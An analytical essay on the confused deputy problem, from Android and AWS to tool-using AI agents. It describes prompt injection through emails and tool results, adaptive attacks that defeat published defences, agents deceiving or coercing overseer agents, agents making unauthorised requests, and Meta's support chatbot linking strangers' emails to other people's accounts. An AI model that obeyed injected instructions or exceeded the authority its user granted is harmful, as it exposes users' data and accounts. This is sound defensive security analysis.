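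The confused deputy problem arises on Android phones because a user grants each application its own permissions, but applications can send messages to one another. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an application with a permission does a task for one without it. Android's Settings application, for example, had a component that turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message that the user had pressed a button. The component accepted that message from any application, so an application with none of the required permissions could switch all three.

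Of the 872 applications the researchers surveyed, 320 held notable permissions and exposed at least one component that could run in the background, which meant they might be vulnerable. The researchers then searched the code of the phone's 16 preinstalled system applications for paths from a public entry point to a protected operation. They built working attacks on 15 such paths in 5 of those applications, and they thought their tool had probably missed others.

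Their defence, IPC Inspection, applies Java's default to whole applications. (IPC stands for inter-process communication, meaning messages sent between running programs.) When requester R sends deputy D a message, the operating system replaces D's permissions with P(D) ∩ P(R), the permissions that both applications hold. If R is passing on a request from a third application, R's own permissions have already been reduced in the same way, so D keeps only the permissions held by every application in the chain. To avoid disrupting a user who already has Settings open, the system starts a second copy of the application to handle the message and reduces only that copy's permissions. If a permission includes an amount, the system uses the lower of the two applications' limits.

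Felt and colleagues considered capabilities and rejected them. A deputy could ask its requester for a capability and use that, but a badly written deputy might use its own instead. They did not expect developers to guard against this, since the harm falls on the user and not on the developer. This is probably the best argument for the identity view, because the operating system can work out on whose behalf a program acts even when the program's author has never considered the question.

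IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had found on Android, though they had designed it with those attacks in mind. It can also require an application to hold permissions it never uses directly. Suppose an application asks a notification program to alert the user, and that program does so by text message. Under the intersection rule, the first application must also have permission to send texts. Felt and colleagues call this permission bloat, and it works against least privilege. They suggest that the system could instead ask the user to grant the permission temporarily, but they did not build this.

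### Identifying the customer across two companies

Java and Android can trace the callers because they all run on one machine. When the deputy belongs to another company, the owner of the resource cannot see who asked the deputy to act. *The confused deputy problem*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, covers this situation as cross-account access. In its example, a customer hires a firm called Example Corp to track spending in the customer's cloud account. The customer creates a role, a set of permissions that another account can take on temporarily, and gives Example Corp the role's identifier. Example Corp also tracks spending for many other customers, so it can take on many roles.

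An attacker can exploit this by becoming a customer and entering another customer's role identifier in place of his own. Example Corp's software takes on the role, which AWS allows because Example Corp has permission to do so, and the attacker receives information about the other customer's account.

AWS's remedy is a second value, the external identifier. Example Corp assigns a different one to each customer, and the customer makes it a condition of using the role. Whenever Example Corp takes on a role, it sends the external identifier of the customer it is working for. If the attacker gives Example Corp the victim's role, Example Corp sends the attacker's own external identifier with it, and AWS refuses the request.

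Unlike the random part of a web-key, an external identifier does not have to be secret, because an attacker who knows the victim's identifier still cannot make Example Corp send it on his behalf. AWS wants the provider to generate the identifier for the same reason. If customers could choose their own, the attacker could enter the victim's, and the identifier would not reliably show whose rights a request uses.

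The check also depends on both companies setting it up correctly. AWS tells providers to test each new role and not to store its identifier if they can take on the role without the right external identifier. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* quotes a study by Kesten Broughton of Praetorian Security, in which 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external identifier correctly, though this figure does not measure successful attacks. FireMon describes the study as covering cloud security products, so many of the vendors presumably understood access control well.

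### An agent with two identities

Companies often give an AI agent the kind of access Tymshare gave its compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviews the controls large cloud providers offer for agents. These controls can restrict which categories of tool an agent may call, but the service that receives the call gets only the agent's identity, not the limits a human sponsor set. The service therefore can't distinguish an employee's request from an administrator's.

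Under the identity view, the agent has its own identity and also carries the user's, and a service performs an operation only if both have permission. A manager who may approve payments up to £5,000 can therefore work through an agent with a limit of £500, and the lower limit applies. An agent that used the user's login would be simpler to build, but the company could not give it fewer rights than the user has or suspend it without locking the user out, and the records would not show which of the two had acted.

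The rule would stop an employee from using an agent to get everyone's salary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a condition for a confused deputy: the agent has rights to the target, but the user does not. A database that checks only the agent's rights would return the salaries, while one that requires both the agent and the user to have rights would refuse. A payroll manager has the right to see the salaries, so the agent could still answer her.

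Attaching the right user to the query is hard. The paper classes the salary case as a violation of source authorisation, one of its four security properties. But an instruction satisfies the paper's formal definition of that property whenever it comes from an authenticated source, and the employee has logged in. Another property, data isolation, can catch the query, because it requires every source of the values in a tool call to have permission to send them to the call's destination. If the system traces the query to the employee, it finds no pair (employee, personnel database) in R and stops the call. However, the agent composed the query, and the paper treats the agent as the source of text it generates. A system that traced the query only to the agent would find the agent's permission and run the query.

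The software around the model should therefore take the user's identity from the login session and attach it to each call. If the model filled in the identity, an employee could claim to be the head of payroll, and the model might pass that claim on as fact. For the same reason, the party making a request must not be able to choose the external identifier.

The two-permission rule gives the following results, assuming that the company publishes average salaries but not individual ones.

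| Request | User has the right | Agent has the right | Result under the rule | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for all salaries | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| A payroll manager asks for all salaries | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| An employee asks for the average salary in her grade | No, since it requires reading other people's records | Yes | Refused | Allowed |
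| An email in a manager's inbox asks for a payment | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |

To report an average salary, the agent has to use a right that the requester lacks, and the company wants it to, as with Tymshare's statistics file. The usual remedy is an exception like `doPrivileged`, in this case a separate operation that reads the records and returns only an average. Somebody has to write and review each exception, because even an average reveals a person's salary when a grade has only one employee.

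### Tokens that name both parties

Services run by different companies need a common way to exchange this information. Many use OAuth, a set of standards that lets a user give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. The program receives an access token and presents it with each request. The token has an expiry time and a list of scopes, which are broad permissions such as `files.read`.

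An extension called token exchange lets an agent send the user's token to an authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity. The server can then issue a new token for a particular service, stating that this agent acts for this user. The service can look up the permissions of both. If the new token named only the user, the service could not apply the agent's limits, and if it named only the agent, the service would have to rely on the agent's permissions, as Tymshare's operating system relied on the compiler's.

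The two names do not identify the task the user requested. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the purpose of the task, the documents it concerns or when the permission should end. A second extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for one specific transaction. A token could then allow a single payment of £400 to one supplier's account, and the payment service would reject a different amount or account. An agent with only this token could do far less damage than one with a general right to make payments.

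The protection depends on where the details come from. If a user enters the supplier's account number, the token restricts the agent to that account, but if the agent copies the number from an email, the authorisation server may issue a valid token to pay whoever wrote the email. Attempts to derive permissions from a user's plain-language instructions have the same problem. The review describes one such system, PAuth, and warns that a manipulated prompt may lead it to request wider permissions than the user intended.

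### Where a chain of agents loses the limit

In the invoice example, the user asked only for a summary, but a message led the first agent to pass a payment request to a finance agent. Let U, A and F be the permissions of the user, the first agent and the finance agent, and let T be the actions the task requires, which are reading the messages and writing a summary. The payment is in U because the user may pay bills, and in F because paying bills is the finance agent's job, but it is not in T.

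A check on the whole chain of callers, as in Java, would require the payment to be in U ∩ A ∩ F. If the company gave the first agent permission only to read, the payment is not in A and the check would stop it. This is an advantage over checking only the last caller, as the payment service does in the example. But a general office assistant may summarise invoices on Monday and pay them on Tuesday. The payment is then in A as well, so every identity in the chain has the right to make it, and only T rules it out.

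The limit disappears when the first agent hands over to the second, because T exists only as a sentence in the first agent's instructions and that agent writes a new request. According to the review, an agent may summarise a task or pass on only part of its description, so context can be lost at each step. Sending the user's name along the chain would not help, since the user does have the right to make payments.

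The limit survives the hand-over only if it is part of the credential. One design uses macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions before passing them on. The first agent would start with a token for reading one inbox, and any token it derived for the finance agent would be at least as narrow, so the payment tool would reject it. The restrictions work only if the service that receives the token can interpret them. A payment service can enforce "no payments", for example, but not "for the invoice summary only".

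Newer proposals for agents also record how each token came from the one before. The review treats the agreement among these proposals as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, and calling it standard practice would be premature. The proposals take attenuation from the capability tradition, so the two views have much in common here. A designer can keep identity-based permissions at the services and pass narrower tokens between agents.

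Someone still has to turn the user's request into a list of permissions. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal and leaves the agent to work out the operations. Software could fix the permissions before the agent opens any messages, so that no message could widen them, but it might omit an operation the agent later needs. A broader list avoids that problem but gives an attacker more permissions to exploit. The permissions must also expire with the task, because a token may otherwise remain valid after the work is finished.

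Even a correct list of permissions may not be enough when operations combine. A user may let an agent read a confidential file and also send email. Each call passes a check of both the user's and the agent's permissions, but together the calls can send the file to a stranger. To prevent this, the system has to take earlier steps into account, for instance by recording that the text of the email came from the file.

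### Text from someone with no rights

The same problem arises with a single agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes an agent that is summarising customer emails, one of which contains an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address. The user may read the data and send email, and so may the agent. Both pairs are in R, so the service has no basis for refusing.

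One could also treat the email's writer as a third party and require his permission, which would be consistent with the rule. He has no rights in the user's account, so his set of permissions there, O, is empty, and so is U ∩ A ∩ O. This would stop the attack, but once the agent had opened a message from a stranger, it could no longer do the job the user wanted it for, such as filing the message, replying to it or looking up the order it mentioned.

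Felt and colleagues faced the same choice on Android. Their mechanism, IPC Inspection, lowers an application's permissions when it receives a request but not when it receives a reply. They knew that a privileged application could therefore ask an unprivileged one for information and be led by a malicious answer to do something harmful. They accepted this gap because closing it would have broken applications that legitimately relied on answers from less privileged ones, and because they judged attacks through replies to be uncommon.

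An older method, history-based access control, lowers a program's permissions after a reply and lets the program restore them once it has validated the reply. Felt and colleagues rejected this because developers might restore the permissions automatically whenever an operation failed. Validation is also harder for an agent. A program that expects a number can check that it received one, but an agent that expects an email has to decide whether a sentence in it is information for the user or an attempt to give orders, and a list of permissions doesn't help it decide.

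Felt and colleagues did not block attacks through replies, which may have been uncommon between Android applications in 2011. But an agent that handles email works mostly from text that other people have written, so replies are the main route for prompt injection.

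## The view that the deputy should judge whose request it follows

A competent reader can often tell information from an attempt to give orders, even where a list of permissions is no help. Suppose a bookkeeper receives an email asking her to send a supplier's next payment to a new account. She is allowed to pay that supplier, so a permissions check would let the payment through. But she may know that the supplier has used the same bank for ten years, and she can telephone to ask. On this view, developers should concentrate on making the deputy better at recognising whose request it is following and whether the request makes sense.

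Hardy's compiler could not judge whether to follow a request, because nothing in its code connected the name (SYSX)BILL with invoices. A person doing the compiler's job by hand would probably have paused before writing debugging text over a file called BILL. A capable language model can also use the file's name as a clue, unlike the compilers, browsers and phone applications that earlier researchers studied as deputies.

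Judgement matters most in open-ended work, where nobody can list the permitted actions in advance. A user who asks an agent to sort out a delayed order doesn't know whether that will take a search, an email to the courier or a refund. Fixed rules also block requests that a company would want to grant. The rule that both user and agent must have permission stopped an employee from learning the average salary in her grade, which a payroll clerk could have told her.

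### What the clerk used to check

Stack Overflow's June 2026 essay *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that organisations relied on this kind of judgement more than they realised. Much of their authorisation was never written into software and depended on the discretion of whoever stood between a request and the system. The essay's main case is the Instagram takeovers, in which Meta's AI support assistant attached strangers' email addresses to other people's accounts. A human support worker might have sensed that something was wrong when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email, and refused. The developers of the systems behind that worker had assumed that somebody would be there to object.

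Stack Overflow concludes that developers should find out what the clerk used to check and write those checks as code, rather than rely on the agent to exercise a clerk's discretion. It argues that a more capable model in the same position would have handed over the same accounts "with better grammar".

That conclusion seems right for account recovery, because a database records who owns an account and judging a chat can't establish it. It is less convincing for the bookkeeper. Her suspicion rests on years of invoices and on the tone and timing of one email, and she might not be able to say beforehand what would make her suspicious. Her company could turn part of this into a rule, such as delaying every payment to a new account, but that would also delay payments to honest suppliers. The essay also assumes that the clerk is reliable, but fraudsters fool clerks too, and Stack Overflow gives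 no figure for how often.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers try to train part of this judgement into models. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. OpenAI's current version puts the system message from the model's provider first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, and finally the results of tool calls, which include any email or web page the agent retrieves. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and the user asks for the answer. A model that follows the ranking helps the user factor the equation instead.

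In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule formally. Let S be the set of responses that satisfy the higher-ranked messages, and L the set of responses that satisfy the next message down. If S and L overlap, the model chooses a response from S ∩ L. If they don't, it ignores the lower message and chooses from S.

This rule settles direct conflicts, but it helps less in the invoice case, where the user asked for a summary and an email asked for a payment. Doing both satisfies both messages, so the rule, read literally, allows the payment. Guo and colleagues clearly do not want this, since they treat tool results as untrusted and count it a success when the model ignores an instruction planted there. But the rule does not state that limit, so the model has to infer it from the user's purpose.

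*The Instruction Hierarchy*, the 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, relied on such inferences from the start. They thought that refusing every instruction in untrusted text might make a worse product, because some of those instructions are harmless. They wanted the model to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports the higher-ranked goals or works against them. For example, if a user asks an agent to register her for a conference, the agent has to follow the instructions on the registration page.

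To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a rule in a high-ranking message, such as never to reveal a PIN, and left a lower-ranking message blank. A second model filled in the blank with an attempt to make the model being trained break the rule, then tested and revised the attempt. A short program scored the response, because a model acting as judge can make mistakes. The researchers kept the tasks easy so that a failure would indicate confusion about rank rather than a lack of skill. They also included harmless requests worded to look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

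They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, this way. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The human testers, who were the closest in the study to real attackers, still succeeded nearly 12% of the time after the training.

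### One stream of text

The software around a model tracks which message came from the user and which from a web page, but the model receives them as a single text in which only labels mark the difference. Those labels have an effect only because of the model's training. An outsider can therefore write text that imitates a system message, and Guo and colleagues included such attacks in their tests.

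Better labels would not remove every difficulty, because whether a message is an instruction or data can depend on the situation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes the same email in two situations. In one, the email contains no instruction for the agent, while in the other it implies a request to share project details, which the system message forbids. A colleague's question about the latest dates is likewise only information if the user wants a summary of her inbox, but a task if the user has asked the agent to deal with her messages.

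The labels are also coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current methods rank instructions by a few role labels that developers fix during training. An email from the user's manager and one from a stranger therefore both arrive as tool results with the same rank, though the bookkeeper would treat them very differently.

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs that text. He sees no equivalent for a language model. He argues that ranking instructions, marking data and detecting attacks all try to impose a distinction between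 instructions and data that the technology does not make. He thinks developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful, but that there is a good chance they will never prevent them as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee a model's resistance, but it does not show that resistance must be low. People also take in orders and information through the same eyes, and bookkeepers still learn not to obey every letter they open. We can find out how often an outsider will fool a model only by measuring it, because the way the model computes its next word does not determine the rate.

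### Attackers who adapt

It is hard to measure how well a defence works, because attackers change their methods once they know what it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model break its rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence. Some attacks came from programs that repeatedly rewrote a message based on the model's responses, and others came from more than 500 people in an online competition. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

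Two defences relied on wording alone. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text as data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. As few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

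Separate programs that scan for hostile text did little better. The search program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth. Many of the successful messages did not look hostile, and a scanner strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much harmless text. In a selected subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every test.

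These results apply to determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power, and their search program could see a scanner's confidence score, which someone sending a single email could not. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the defenders' original claims than about how often an ordinary agent will fail. It also gives some support to generating new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed collection. In earlier work on image recognition, models gained real resistance only when developers did this, and OpenAI's recent methods, including the one in *IH-Challenge*, do the same.

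### Results for current models

OpenAI trained its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which reduces failures from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. When a user tried to override the system's or developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red for these tests, so a person with a new idea might do considerably better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar gap for the earlier GPT-5.6, with few failures when attackers typed in the chat and more when attacks came through tools and outside content.

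Anthropic compares models from several companies on a benchmark it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes it as 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for Claude Opus 5. An attacker succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% with up to 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, failed in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is wide, although the ranking should be treated with caution because Anthropic helped design the benchmark, and the comparison predates Astra.

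The same model can also resist attacks well in one setting and badly in another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Coding tasks can be vulnerable too. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts, and that safeguards reduced this to 2.09%.

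The Decoder reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks against Opus 5 working in a browser across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Hostile requests that look like part of the job

Companies sometimes run agents on cheaper models instead of flagships to save money when an agent handles thousands of messages. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares 27 models. In each trial, the agent read text that asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagships at a mean rate of 18.9%. These are attempts in a sandbox, where the test software prevented any real harm, so they are not rates of successful theft.

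Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's larger model of the same generation, never did. Both groups contain models with high rates, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Price also reflects other differences between models, such as age and size. For a company choosing a model, that model's own result is a better guide than the average for its price group.

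Mellafe Zuvic also tested some models with a crude version of the same request, which was not written to fit the user's task. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action in response to the crude version, but did so in 57.1% of trials when the request seemed to be part of the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, became more vulnerable in English but less vulnerable in Spanish.

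These results reveal a weakness in the 2024 proposal. If a model follows instructions because they seem to serve the user's goal, attackers have a reason to make hostile instructions look useful. The bookkeeper has the same weakness, since a skilled fraudster would write to her about an invoice she is expecting.

### When the requester is another agent

An agent may also have to judge requests from other agents, which can argue back. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inter-Agent Influence*, using reviews of a data-protection proposal, a piece of code and a research report. An overseeing agent checked each one against a written policy, and each had a fault that justified rejection. The researchers told the proposing agent to win approval through persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

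When the proposing agent attempted the method and followed its instructions, the approval rate rose by 35.5 percentage points with deception, 17.7 with persuasion and 15.0 with coercion. The design may explain part of the increase, because a proposer using one of these methods could continue after a rejection, while a comparison run ended at the overseer's first decision. The overseers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, which are not the strongest models available. The researchers instructed the proposing agents to use these methods, so the results do not show how often agents would use them unprompted.

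The overseers were better at resisting pressure than false information. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it did not affect their assessment. But in code review, they approved some proposals partly because of claims about how the software would run. The proposer could not have known whether these claims were true, yet the overseer repeated them as fact. Account recovery has the same problem, since a deputy can recognise a bad argument and still lack the fact it needs.

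An agent can also have its facts right and still exceed its authority. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) gave an agent the job of preparing a brief, without permission to release it. A second agent then asked for the brief to be released. The first agent made an unauthorised request in 43.3% of the 60 runs where the second agent only asked, and in 96.7% of 60 matched runs where the second agent also cited an earlier agreement to help with the brief. The brief was accurate and properly supported in every run, and the user's permissions never changed.

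Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, in 1,260 runs of two fictional tasks, so the rates probably do not apply to flagship models. Showing the agent where each claim came from increased unauthorised requests under attack from 47.5% to 76.25%, so more context does not always improve a deputy's judgement. A visible chain of sources may make a request look better founded than it is. The rate fell to 15% when the agent was instead told to check both the evidence and the limits of its permission, and was given the results of an evidence check.

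### How many failures are tolerable

Suppose an agent reads 200 hostile messages a year and its model fails on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that it resists all 200 is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one failure in the year. A company with 1,000 such agents would expect about 200 failures a year. To cut one agent's yearly chance of failure to 1%, developers would have to reduce the failure rate to about one in 20,000 messages.

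The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model with up to 100 attempts. The table compares these results, and the later ones for Anthropic's models, with what independent attempts would produce.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
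|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if they were independent, presumably because some situations are easy to exploit and in others almost every attack fails. For a single agent that receives many similar messages, 18% may therefore be too high. Across many agents, the same dependence makes a bad year worse. A thousand agents running one model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to all of them, whereas a thousand bookkeepers are unlikely to fall for the same letter at once.

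The rate also depends on who is attacking. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent will send only the messages that worked there, so a figure of one in 1,000 from a laboratory test would mean little. Practising on the company's own agent is riskier because, as David C points out, failed tool calls may expose the attacker while the attack is still being refined.

Whether a failure rate is tolerable also depends on how much damage each failure does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. At one failure in 1,000, the agent in the example fails about once every five years on average. If each failure costs £500, the expected loss is £100 a year, which many companies would accept for an agent that sorts the post. If each failure could cost £5 million, the expected loss is up to £1 million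 a year, and a small company might not survive the first failure. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

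## Where the fault lay when deployed agents misused their authority

After an incident, a company has to decide whether to change the model or the software around it, and public accounts often disagree about which was at fault. Making the model harder to fool helps only if its judgement failed. A useful test is to imagine changing one part at a time. The model shares the fault if a better model would have prevented the harm, and the software shares it if an ordinary check would have prevented the harm whatever text the model produced. In some incidents, both are at fault.

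### The Instagram takeovers

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts, promising "faster and simpler" recovery, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The following March, Meta said it was extending AI support to every account on both services, with the power to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which first reported the hacking.

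Attackers found that they could take over someone else's account by asking the assistant, without proving that they owned it. In a video that 404 Media describes, the attacker types a username and his own email address and asks the assistant to link them. The assistant then sent a one-time code to the new address, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and the attacker could use that code to reset the password.

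Instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026. That weekend, pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Other attackers targeted short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars. Engadget reports that Meta confirmed the break-in to the Obama White House account but did not explain how it happened.

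The attacks had started weeks earlier. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record 20,225 people affected, and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Each takeover may have looked like a successful recovery in the company's logs, which would help to explain the delay. The listing gives no end date, but Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) puts the end in early June, when Meta said it had secured the chatbot. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of further hijackings after the company announced a fix.

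Whittaker writes that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people, but the number of victims may be lower. In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count of 37 people in that state an upper bound because some of the account owners may have logged in legitimately. If Meta compiled the national figure the same way, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

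Reports also disagreed on whether two-factor login, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, protected accounts. Meta says attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that attackers had bypassed it entirely, and Android Authority relayed a claim by the researcher Jane Manchun Wong that somebody had hijacked a secondary account of hers that used it. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that accounts with two-factor login received password resets but that nobody took them over. Meta's version seems more likely, because the hackers who published the video said the same and had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. Somebody may have hijacked Wong's account in some other way.

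### A broken check or a bad design

Meta wrote in its letter that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". That code should have checked that the address the requester gave matched the one on the account, and rejected the request if it didn't. Instead, it sent a password-reset link to the address the requester gave. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to repair this check and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms, but the letter mentions no change to the model.

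Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", did not blame the model's gullibility either. He wrote that the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, and that nobody should connect a support bot to a process that lets it hand over an account in one step. He is right about the term, because Meta built this assistant to take requests from whoever was in the chat, and the attacker did not need deceptive wording.

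Both accounts put the fault in the software, but Meta describes a sound design with one broken check, while Willison thinks the assistant should never have had the power. Meta's explanation comes from its own lawyer, and outsiders cannot inspect the code, but it fits the evidence. If Meta had replaced the assistant with a web form that asked for a username and an email address, the same faulty code would have sent the same link. A working check would have blocked the link however the request was worded.

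The video raises a difficulty for Meta's explanation, though. The system should send a reset link only to an email address on file for the account, but the attacker in the video first asked the assistant to link his address to the account. If the assistant could add an address because a stranger asked, the attacker's address would be on file by the time the system checked it, and even a repaired check would let him through. The rule therefore has to cover changes to the addresses on file as well, for instance by requiring confirmation from an existing one. In its letter, Meta promises to verify addresses against existing account information before any reset but does not discuss linking. Willison's criticism of the design goes further than Meta's explanation on this point.

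A stricter rule could also shut out people who have lost their old mailbox along with their password. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that lists relinking a lost email address among the jobs Meta wanted the assistant to do. For those users, somebody has to weigh other evidence, and it has to be evidence that a stranger could not produce. Meta's system seems to have relied partly on location, and attackers got past that with a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another place.

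### Comparison with the compiler

The four questions produce nearly the same answers for the Instagram case as for Hardy's.

| Question | Tymshare's compiler | Instagram's account recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | A user running the compiler | A stranger in a support chat |
| Who held the right? | The compiler, through home files license | Meta's recovery system, which could reset passwords |
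| Who chose the target? | The user, who typed (SYSX)BILL | The stranger, who typed a username and an email address |
| Where did the system check the right? | At the opening of the file, against the compiler's rights | In the recovery code, which failed to compare the address with the account |

In both cases the requester supplied a name and the service supplied the right. Like Hardy's user, the stranger had authority without permission.

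The main difference is that Tymshare knew who its user was and could have checked the request against his rights. Account recovery is for people who cannot log in, so a rule requiring both the user and the agent to have permission cannot be applied, because the user's identity has not been established. Recovery by email avoids this problem because it does not require identifying the person in the chat. A reset link works like one of Close's web-keys, since anyone who holds it can set a new password. If the system sends the link only to an address on file, it reaches the account's owner even when a stranger requested it. Meta's system instead sent the link to whatever address the requester chose.

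### The same attacks with and without an agent

Nobody outside Meta can rerun the takeovers with a form in place of the assistant, but *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang and Hu, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 44 other flaws. Yang and Hu set up twelve families of web applications, including online shops and publishing systems, with documented flaws in the backend, the server software that holds the data and enforces the rules. They tried to exploit each flaw in three ways.

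1. They attacked the application through its ordinary web interface, to confirm that the flaw was real.
2. A script carried out the attack through a set of operations designed for agents.
3. An agent received the attack as a user's instructions and chose its own calls to the same operations.

The difference between the first two shows the effect of the agent interface, and the difference between the last two shows what the agent adds or prevents. The interface's designers worked from ordinary tasks and did not see the flaws. The researchers judged success by checking the application itself, such as whether a balance had changed, and ignored the agent's account of what it had done.

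In the main version, each business task had one tool. The script and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded with the same 40 of the 44 flaws, or 91%. The other four attacks needed an operation or input that the interface did not offer. In 35 cases the agent passed the attack on unchanged, and in four it altered a detail such as a file name without making the attack harmless.

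In the last case, the agent supplied steps that the attacker had left out. A shop's refund system had a flaw that let a customer get his money back without returning the item. The attacker's request described only the final step, which produced no refund when the researchers ran it alone. The agent first looked up the order and opened a return, and the shop issued the refund.

Yang and Hu attribute none of the failed cases to a refusal, even though some requests openly stated the malicious aim. But the researchers repeated each request five times and counted a flaw as exploitable if any attempt succeeded, so an agent could have refused most attempts without changing the total. They also gave the agents no security instructions beyond the vendors' defaults.

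Changing the agent made little difference, far less than changing the interface did. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, matched Claude Code with 40 flaws. Grok Build, running Grok 4.7, reached 38. It missed the other two because it made malformed calls or gave up, and it made similar errors in legitimate work.

| What the interface offered the agent | Flaws it could exploit | Ordinary tasks the interface supported |
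|---|---|---|
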